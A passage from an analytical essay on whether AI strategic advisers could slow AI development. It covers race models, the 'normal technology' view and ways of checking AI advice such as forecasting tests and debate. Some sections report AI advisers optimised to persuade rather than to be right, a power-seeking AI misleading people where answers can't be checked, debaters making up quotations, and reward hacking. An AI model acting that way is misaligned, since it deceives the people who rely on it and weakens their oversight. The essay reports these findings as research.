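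All these calculations assume a slowdown that works as intended. Bostrom lists many ways a real one could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Progress in chips and algorithms could continue during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. A pause that came too early could also make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Carlsmith worries most that an international slowdown would concentrate power, or give authoritarian countries time to catch up with democracies. Bostrom considers it safer for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks current leads are only a few months.

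In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance faster, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour reaching powerful AI quickly in many scenarios, but he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. An honest adviser would have to put a value on each of the drawbacks he lists, and nobody has good numbers for them.

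### The view that AI is a normal technology

Accurate analysis could also favour going ahead if it found little danger in the first place. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed the world. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They think people who expect utopia and people who expect disaster tend to share that view.

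Much of their case rests on how slowly technologies spread. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and the process by which people adopt and adapt to those products. He points to a large gap between AI models and useful products, and notes that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. If AI transforms society over decades, institutions have time to notice and correct problems.

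Narayanan and Kapoor also think that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse. In the two-world example, they think the low-risk world is much more likely and that slowing down would do more harm than campaigners assume.

They have continued to defend this position. They renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and are expanding the essay into a book, planned for 2027. When an interviewer for Persuasion (2026) objected that a technology on the scale of electricity is hardly normal, Narayanan replied that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take AI seriously. The two also want outsiders to check developers' claims. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,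 2026) uses one such claim to argue for independent evaluation. An AI adviser that relied on companies' announcements could easily overestimate how close the danger is.

The argument from slow adoption is more convincing for hospitals and courts than for an intelligence explosion. The first users of an AI system that can do AI research would be the developers who built it, and they have strong reasons to adopt it at once. Anthropic reported a sharp rise in the share of its research led by its own models, which suggests that such adoption can happen quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research inside a company still has to pass through slow experiments and real-world testing before it changes much outside it.

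*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, suggests that the essay it rebuts remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The writer admits to sharing that wish. This might explain the essay's popularity, but it does not show that the essay is wrong.

An adviser could give their view considerable weight without being biased or corrupt, since expert forecasts of the danger differ widely. Even partial agreement with them could change an actor's decision. In the two-world example, the cautious actor would stop slowing down if an adviser persuaded it to lower its estimated probability of the high-risk world from 20% to 14%.

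### If the answer is to go on

Supporters of the proposal can reply that good advice is worth having whatever it recommends. Some benefits Forethought hopes for, such as making people harder to manipulate, do not depend on AI slowing down. Free information cannot lower the expected gain of a single decision-maker who knows how reliable it is, because they can always ignore it. Needless delay is also a mistake. If superintelligence would be safe and could prevent most deaths, each year of waiting would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about AI, so they could support some of the same tools as the campaigners they disagree with.

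This reply is a major concession, because it turns a plan for slowing AI down into a plan for making better decisions. Better decisions lead to a slowdown only if the risk is high enough and delay does little enough harm. Someone who pays for AI advisers in the hope of restraint is relying on both conditions being true, and Goldhaber accepts that they may not be.

The reply also measures success by the client's values. When the cautious actor in the example speeds up, everyone else shares the extra risk of catastrophe, while the actor may get much of the benefit. People who value their safety more than the actor does could reasonably wish that the actor had stayed ignorant and cautious. The rule that free information cannot hurt also holds only for an actor whose choices do not affect what others do. When rivals see the same analysis and respond to one another, better information can leave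 them all worse off.

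## The objection that a clearer view would speed up the race

In the permit example, a careful AI adviser would tell the minister how great the danger is, how much her country would gain by having the new model first, and how far behind the rival is. She has a reason to wait if the danger is greater than she thought, but usually a reason to hurry if the gain is larger or the rival is closer than she thought. Her counterpart in the rival government may be reading much the same analysis. The objection is that what they learn about the gain and the rival could outweigh what they learn about the danger, so that both sides take more risk than before.

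Philosophers, economists and political scientists have studied this with mathematical models of races. The results depend heavily on how likely a competitor with a small lead is to win.

### A race that the best performer always wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus *s*. The team with the best performance wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

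A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe win is for a team than its own. When enmity is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses precautions of *s*, the other team can overtake it by going just below *s* − 0.2. By overtaking, the second team expects a payoff of about *s* − 0.2. By letting the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking pays whenever *s* is above 0.2 ÷ *e*, so the leader has to cut its precautions to that level before the second team gives up. In general:

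*s* = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 results in a precaution level of only 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. Both teams would be better off if the leader won with full precautions, but the leader would risk being overtaken if it took them.

This formula already covers news about the rival, which changes the lead, and news about the prize, which changes *e*. It leaves out news about the danger, because the model fixes the value of a disaster at 0. One can add this by making a disaster worth −*d*. The same reasoning then gives *s* = lead × (1 + *d*) ÷ *e*. The table starts from the example above and changes what both teams believe:

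| What both teams learn | Lead | Enmity | *d* | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The race is closer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.125 | 88% |
| Losing would be worse | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A disaster would be worse | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

News about the danger makes the race much safer on its own, but combined with the other news it leaves the race slightly more dangerous than at the start. A more alarming finding about the danger would reverse this. Setting *d* = 2 in the last row would lower the chance of disaster to 70%.

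Armstrong and his co-authors are best known for a claim about what the teams know of their capabilities. They compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability (not even their own), in which each team knows only its own, and in which everyone knows everything. Capabilities are random, anywhere between 0 and a maximum. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
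|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Two teams that know neither team's capability each have an even chance of winning, and in these examples cutting corners doesn't raise that chance enough to justify the added risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when the other team is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, even two very strong teams take large risks if their capabilities are close. Closely matched pairs are more common than pairs of weak teams when capabilities vary widely, which explains the first row.

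In the second row, sharing the knowledge makes the race safer than keeping it private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, although they conclude more simply that information increases the risk. Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but a company that has already built and tested powerful models cannot return to it. For such a company, the useful comparison is between private and shared knowledge, and in the model, either can be safer.

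### Adding luck

In real research, the stronger team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the earlier model but add luck. Two states have capabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂ and choose precautions *s*₁ and *s*₂, so their performances are *k*₁ = *x*₁ − *s*₁ and *k*₂ = *x*₂ − *s*₂. The chance that state 1 wins is a logistic function of these:

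*P*₁ = exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small lead in performance brings victory. If a state performs 0.1 better than its rival, it wins 50% of the time when *m* is 0, 62% when *m* is 5 and 99% when *m* is 50. With enmity *e* as before, state 1 expects:

*s*₁ × *P*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *s*₂ × (1 − *P*₁)

The first part comes from the state's own safe victory, and the second from its rival's. When each state knows the other's capability and *m* grows without limit, the leader's precautions approach lead ÷ *e*, as in the older model. The other state's precautions approach (1 − *e*) times that level.

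For an enmity of 0.8, these limits give a leader with a small lead of 0.1 precautions of 0.125, and a leader with a large lead of 0.6 precautions of 0.75. At lower decisiveness there is no simple formula, but one can find each state's best choice numerically from the payoffs above. The chances of disaster are:

| Decisiveness | Small lead (0.1) | Large lead (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2 | 0% | 3% |
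| *m* = 5 | 49% | 27% |
| *m* without limit | 88% | 25% |

Decisiveness matters a great deal when the race is close. If cutting corners only slightly improves the chance of winning, two evenly matched states can both take full precautions. At *m* = 2, the larger lead is a little more dangerous because the weaker state trims its precautions, hoping for a lucky win.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also average over all the capabilities the states might have. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, private knowledge is more dangerous, because a weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts corners on safety in the hope that the rival is weak too. A race in which states don't know their own capability is always at least as safe as one with private knowledge.

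The paper illustrates its model with historical races. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, when the United States was only about four months from its own first satellite, and the Americans sped up. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race with its rivals. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States hurried to catch a Soviet lead that did not exist. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how often each one operates, because the paper picks a case to fit each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge.

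Both models first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension and find that the danger grows when the loser's precautions also matter, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. If both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.8 and nobody knows either side's capabilities, precautions fall by up to 40%. This version is probably closer to AI, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

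### Laggards who gamble

A close race can be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state has little capability, that state waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is not far behind, it uses the technology now, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

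An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the weaker state's rival is certain to win safely if the weaker state waits. If it gambles, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a 30% chance that the rival still wins safely. With the payoffs used above and an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 and gambling 0.61, so the state waits. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.4 and gambling 0.52, so it gambles. A much weaker state, with only a 5% chance of winning and the same 30% chance of disaster, would still wait at that enmity. An adviser who tells a capable laggard exactly how far behind it is may therefore provoke the gamble, while the same news might persuade a hopeless laggard to drop out.

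*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a laboratory game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and a participant's own early choices all contributed to unsafe development, so attitudes to risk alone could not explain it. Volunteers in an idealised game are a weak guide to how heads of government would act, but the result suggests that information about a rival can change behaviour even when the danger has not changed.

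*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because something has become safer. Suppose two states have a powerful system with a 20% chance of disaster but use a weaker one with a 2% chance. If researchers halve the powerful system's risk and both states then consider it safe enough to use, the chance of disaster for each use rises from 2% to 10%. The paper finds that this can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when states are not yet using their riskiest technology. An accurate report that a model has become safer could have the same effect, because the report persuades the client to use the model.

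### What the early models leave out

Much of the result in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on its assumption that the best performer takes the whole prize. A tiny improvement in performance can then turn certain defeat into certain victory, so a team that is nearly level has a huge incentive to cut its precautions a little further. Ignorance weakens this incentive because no team knows exactly how much performance it needs to win. Luck and a worthwhile reward for second place weaken it too, so if either is already present, hiding capabilities adds much less safety.

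No one in either basic model learns how dangerous the technology is. Everyone knows from the start how precautions reduce the chance of disaster and is uncertain only about capability. The models therefore support a warning about reports on rivals, but they do not show whether people would slow down once they understood the danger. The closest result comes from another extension by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, in which states take at least as much care when a disaster would do them more harm on average.

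The models also leave out agreements. Each side chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the other does. Armstrong and his co-authors mention agreements as a way to escape a race to the bottom, and note that secrecy makes them harder to reach. In two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, rivals can watch each other over time.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, two firms keep developing a technology until they choose to stop permanently. Further development raises a firm's profit but increases the risk of a disaster that ends both firms'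 profits.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, development never goes beyond the point where a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. For example, another year's work might raise its profit by 5% while adding a 6% risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain.

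Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. Each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is very low, both race until disaster strikes. At a middling level of trust, both might stop immediately, but with quicker detection each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Better monitoring can then prevent the early stop, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it.

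Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the most advanced firm moves ahead of it. Suppose a year of work at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 6%, and safety research moves half as fast as that. Suppose also that being ahead of safety research always carries the same yearly risk of disaster. The model then gives these results:

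| Yearly risk of disaster | Can both firms keep to the pace of safety research? |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | No, because both earn more if they race together |
| 2% to 5% | Only if each discovers the other's cheating soon enough |
| Above 5% | Yes, even if they can hide their progress for a long time |

Each year, racing puts a firm half a year's work further ahead than keeping pace would. If both firms race, each gains 2%, half of the 4% difference between the two effects on profit. A firm that races alone gains 5%, half of 10%. Between 2% and 5%, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat that its rival will respond can deter each one from racing.

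In this model, information about danger and information about rivals can both support restraint. Joint restraint is possible if the firms put the yearly risk at 3% but not if they put it at 1%, so an adviser can make it possible by raising their estimate or impossible by lowering it. An evaluator inside each company can expose cheating sooner. Even when restraint is possible, both firms may still race if each expects the other to. The model also assumes that the firms agree on the risk, but real competitors often disagree.

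Other recent models cover the number of competitors and whether the technology is possible at all. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share of those resources goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off from reaching AGI. These firms already understand the danger, so another accurate report about it would not necessarily stop them.

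*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, races are most likely when the countries are nearly level, and a pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks or the perceived harm from a catastrophe grows. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive, so an adviser that showed it could be built might start a race without changing anyone's view of the danger. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

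### How close the competitors are

Whether clearer information about rivals would speed up AI development depends partly on how close those rivals are. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, as Bostrom thinks, a highly decisive race between them would be very dangerous. But developers can already compare one another's released products, so they would know the race was close before an AI adviser told them.

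Governments and developers could use better AI advice to learn more about unreleased systems, since companies use new models internally before they sell them. A comparison of released models may miss that the leader is much further ahead, or that a laggard has already caught up. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes joint restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In a single, highly decisive race, however, revealing that two hidden programmes were level could lead both to cut corners.

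The gap between the United States and China is harder to express as a single number. Roussel and his co-authors combine computing power, research progress and the size of the economy into one measure, but they explore many possible gaps and do not estimate the real one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the two countries as equals and lists this as a limitation. Political arguments often rely on weaker evidence. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute argued against a ban on superintelligence by citing plans by the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba to invest over $53 billion in working toward it. A large budget shows that a competitor is trying, but is weak evidence of how many months behind it is.

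A small gap matters less if small leads rarely decide the outcome. In a plain summary of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI companies regularly publish their results and still invest significantly in safety. The older model predicts that this openness between close rivals leads to a race to the bottom, so they take the companies' behavior as a sign that AI research is uncertain enough to discourage that race. But in their 2023 paper, they reported that experts still thought transformative AI was decades away, and they suggested judging how decisive a race is by how quickly and surely people expect research to succeed. Some people at the leading companies now expect AI systems to build their own successors within a few years, which points towards a more decisive race than Emery-Xu and colleagues had in mind.

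An intelligence explosion could make a lead even more decisive. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a developer that started three months before its rival would make two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, before the rival began. That might be enough to win outright. But the lead might matter much less if slow experiments held the developer back or society took decades to adopt the results, because a company that finished second could then still earn a great deal.

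Nobody can yet measure *m* for AI, and a leader's beliefs about it may matter more than its true value. If an adviser convinces two governments that the first intelligence explosion will settle everything and that losing the race would be terrible, both beliefs encourage them to cut corners. If the evidence supported it, the same adviser could tell them that the second-placed country would keep most of the benefits. That would reduce the pressure to race even if the governments disagreed about how dangerous the technology is.

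## The objection that strategic advice cannot be checked

An adviser that tells two governments how decisive their AI race is could be badly wrong, and neither government would have a good way to find out. A programmer can run code to see whether it works. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an election result next month will soon have another outcome to add to her track record. If an AI adviser tells a minister to wait a year before permitting a training run, the minister has no comparable way to check the advice.

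### Why a recommendation is hard to score

Suppose the minister thinks her own adviser's estimate of the risk of an intelligence explosion (15%) and the developer's (1%) are equally likely to be right. She grants the permit and there is no explosion. This was likely under both estimates (85% and 99%), so her confidence in her adviser's should fall only from 50% to 46%. Ten such training runs without an explosion would lower it to 18% if they were independent and equally risky, but the models would have changed by then.

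If she waits, she learns even less, because she never sees what the training run would have done. A year without a disaster could mean that the pause prevented one or that there was never any danger. The main benefit may come years later, when safety research from that year turns out to matter, and it will be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that has happened since.

Following the advice can also change the outcome. If the adviser predicts that the rival will race, and the minister races in response, the rival probably will race and the prediction will look correct. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) treats forecasts that affect their own outcomes as a distant problem, because they would become a serious one only once people trusted AI forecasters a great deal. But the hope that AI advice will slow AI down depends on people trusting it that much.

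Some of what an adviser produces is much easier to check than the rest:

| Output | Example | How well people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecast | A 70% chance that the developer releases the model by March | Well. The answer arrives within months, and many such answers reveal calibration. |
| Long-range forecast | A 30% chance that AI does most AI research by 2035 | Poorly. There will be an answer, but too late for most decisions that depend on it. |
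| Risk model | A 15% chance of an intelligence explosion, calculated from *r* and the available computing power | In part. Others can check the data and the arithmetic, but may not notice what the model leaves out. |
| Recommendation | Wait a year | Very poorly. Others can check the facts behind it, but not whether another choice would have gone better. |

Wei Dai, who sees the same lack of feedback in philosophy, would start by training AI systems on smaller strategic problems. A single negotiation, for example, has a visible result, but skill at negotiating may not carry over to a choice nobody has faced before.

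### What happens when nobody can check

Forethought expects AI systems to do more and more of the work on epistemic tools. This should improve forecasting tools quickly, because developers can measure whether a change made the forecasts better. Conceptual research is much harder to measure. Someone has to judge whether an explanation made a question clearer or was just satisfying to read, and people are poor at telling the difference in the moment. If developers reward answers people find helpful, they could easily build a tool that is better at persuading than at finding the truth. Forethought calls this danger epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing.

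Suppose a developer tests two versions of an adviser. One is right 80% of the time and convinces 60% of its readers, while the other is right 60% of the time and convinces 80%. A developer that can measure only how many readers are convinced will choose the second, and may make the same kind of choice thousands of times as it improves the product. Finnveden similarly argued in the essay Forethought published in 2024 that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. This can happen without bad intentions, but an AI system that did want power could do further harm by misleading people where they could not check its answers.

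Forethought's other main worry is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre adviser that arrived early could become standard across a government before anyone built a better one, especially if it praised itself and criticised its competitors. Someone with an agenda could also build an adviser that only looked neutral. Forethought still doesn't advise careful developers to hold back, because some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway. It wants tools that outsiders can audit, so people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. An audit might show that an adviser ignored half the evidence, but it could not show that waiting a year was the right choice.

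### Scores, consistency and old data

The most obvious check is the adviser's record on related questions whose answers become known, such as when companies will release new models or how legislatures will vote on AI bills. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that there is little evidence that doing well on current forecasting tests carries over to other questions. An AI system may also have copied its answers from human forecasts found online.

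A good record can also come from luck. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that answers many questions about American politics in 2025 without knowing who will win the 2024 election. If it picks a winner and bases every answer on that guess, it has an even chance of an excellent score. Similarly, an adviser's fifty good forecasts about AI may all depend on one correct guess, that progress would continue.

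Researchers can check some forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Suppose an adviser gives a 40% chance that a new model will automate most AI research, and a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion if it does. The chance that both happen should then be 12%. If the adviser says 20%, at least one of its numbers must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such errors by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Here, a trader could sell the adviser a bet that pays £1 if both events happen, hedge it with bets at the adviser's other two odds, and make 8 pence whatever happens.

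This method can expose a careless adviser but can't identify a good one, because an adviser that put the risk of every training run at zero would still be consistent. Finnveden also suggests measuring how often AI systems contradict themselves when they talk to different audiences, which would show whether two governments were getting different accounts of the same facts.

Researchers can also test advice on past decisions. They could train a model only on text written before August 1945, ask it how the United States should handle nuclear weapons, and compare its answer with what followed. But it is hard to keep later knowledge out. Telling a modern system to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell what date their knowledge comes from. Searches limited to earlier dates can also reveal later events.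 When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, they prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a system on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already knows the answer, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one collection were trivial for similar reasons.

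Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, each trained on data up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. In a test that used 61,000 news headlines to predict share returns, models whose training data covered the test period had a statistically significant advantage. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports only a modest advantage in a similar test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text up to 1913.

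These models are much weaker than the systems that would advise a government. Each *DatedGPT* model has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while leading systems are many times larger. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones when they had to write their own answers. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its models' results as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy, so a poor result from a small model is weak evidence about what a stronger one could do. Finnveden hoped for highly capable models trained only on old data, which would make it possible to test long-range forecasts. Even those tests wouldn't show what would have happened if the United States had chosen differently in 1945.

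### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides which is right. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. The minister could have one system argue for the permit and another argue against it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. In 448 sessions, people judged a claim after two AI systems had debated it. In another 448, they heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate over a single adviser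 was large for people with mainstream views, but for the sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

When the single adviser argued for a false answer, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time. A minister with one persuasive adviser is in a similar position.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 507 people judged statements on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, in most cases before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again produced no improvement. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come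 from people abandoning bad guesses, and its final score was not far above chance. Groups that voted after a debate, with more weight for confident members, reached 65.3%.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of AI judges matters because an adviser may produce far more analysis than people have time to judge.

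All these questions had known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. Carro and colleagues explain that politically polarised topics often have no objective answer, so an experiment can show whether a debate changed someone's mind but not whether it improved their judgment. The same problem applies to the question of whether to pause AI development.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Two people who disagree about a moral theory may still agree that a particular criticism of it is strong. The dataset contains 951 criticisms of positions in subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts rated how central each criticism was to the position, how well it succeeded, and whether its claims were correct.

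Up to six experts, including Finnveden, separately rated 52 criticisms to see how far they agreed, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, each rater's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on average. After discussion, this fell to between 0.06 and 0.07. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.17. Most large disagreements disappeared, even in a case where the raters held opposite views about whether a criticism's conclusion was right. This is encouraging, but a different group might have agreed less, and experts who agree can all be wrong.

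Cooper and colleagues also found that giving models time to reason before answering made little difference. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. This supports Wei Dai's fear that AI will improve fastest where feedback is plentiful.

Researchers who study debate theory split a hard question into smaller ones until a person can judge a single piece. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for one way of doing this, but only if the problem is stable enough. Roughly, this means that small errors about the pieces don't change the overall answer. The minister's question may well fail this condition. A small error in *r*, the returns to research effort, can change the forecast from progress that fades to progress that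 accelerates, and nobody can measure *r* precisely enough to rule out such an error.

Debate also needs a well-informed critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic problems, debate helped a weak judge only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Researchers can tell whether a critic is better only if they know the answers themselves, and nobody knows the answer to the minister's question.

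A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that AI systems can influence a judge by choosing which true things to mention. For example, a debate might correctly establish that the risk is above 10%, while one side fills its speeches with accurate details about the rival's progress. The minister could then believe the correct figure but still feel a strong urge to hurry.

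Developers can also use debates to train AI systems, which might help prevent epistemic misalignment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate training made systems that solve mathematics problems less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring. Extra rounds of debate helped a weaker judge more. But in part of the experiment, one debater routinely made up quotations instead of criticising the mathematics, and the judge was easily swayed.

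### Comparing advisers and asking later ones

Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could each build their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems tend to reach the same conclusions. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Today's systems learn from much of the same text, so they probably fall in between.

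Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, some of which they had deliberately given false beliefs. After a debate, the judges discussed the question among themselves. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. In those panels, judges in the minority gave in about twice as often when they were right as when they were wrong. The judges in the varied panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come only from using different models. The minister would still do well to consult advisers from several developers, and to get each one's answer before it sees the others'.

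Another suggestion is to have a later AI system grade today's advice. An adviser would record its recommended strategy now, and in ten years the most trusted system available would score it. Until then, ministers could use forecasters' predictions of that score. The later system could also score strategies that nobody tried.

But the minister would have to trust both the forecasters and a judge that doesn't exist yet. Forethought worries that when AI systems judge other AI systems, subtle errors in the early ones could grow. A future system built with the help of today's adviser might share the adviser's mistakes and so rate its advice highly. A full test would take ten years, and if the advice led to a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to evaluate it.

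### Human advice is hard to check too

Supporters can reply that leaders already act on advice nobody can check. Generals and diplomats recommend choices that a country makes only once, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. If the minister ignores the AI adviser and grants the permit, she is still choosing a strategy, and she can't check that one any better.

An AI adviser is in some ways easier to examine than a human one. A minister's staff could give it the same case a hundred times, changing one fact each time, and see which changes alter the recommendation. They could remove the applicant's name to see whether it matters. A human adviser, such as a retired general, would remember the previous version of the case. These tests wouldn't prove the advice right, but the minister would know much more about what it depends on than she usually does with human advice.

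This reply is fair, but AI advice also carries a risk that human advice mostly doesn't. One popular model could give the same bad advice to dozens of governments at once, whereas human advisers have different backgrounds and often make different mistakes. Leaders also probably accept advice they can't check most readily when it requires little sacrifice or supports what they already wanted to do. If they followed a recommendation to pause, they would give up something valuable for a benefit they may never be able to see, and anyone who dislikes the recommendation can truthfully say that nobody has shown it to be right.

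## The objection that incentives, not ignorance, stand in the way

According to this objection, many people already think that rushing AI is unwise, but they rush anyway because money, rivalry and politics reward speed. They would already know most of what a better adviser told them. Suppose an adviser proved to a minister that waiting a year to grant a developer's permit was right, and everyone accepted the proof. The developer's investors would still want the new model, and the rival government would still be considering its own permit.

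A commenter on Wei Dai's proposal argued that plenty of people are already good enough at strategy to see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the world. In the commenter's view, AI systems would differ from these people mainly by eventually having much more influence. Carlsmith, who wants significant effort to go towards restraint, calls political will "the first and most central bottleneck" and expects commercial and geopolitical pressures to limit what AI tools can do about it.

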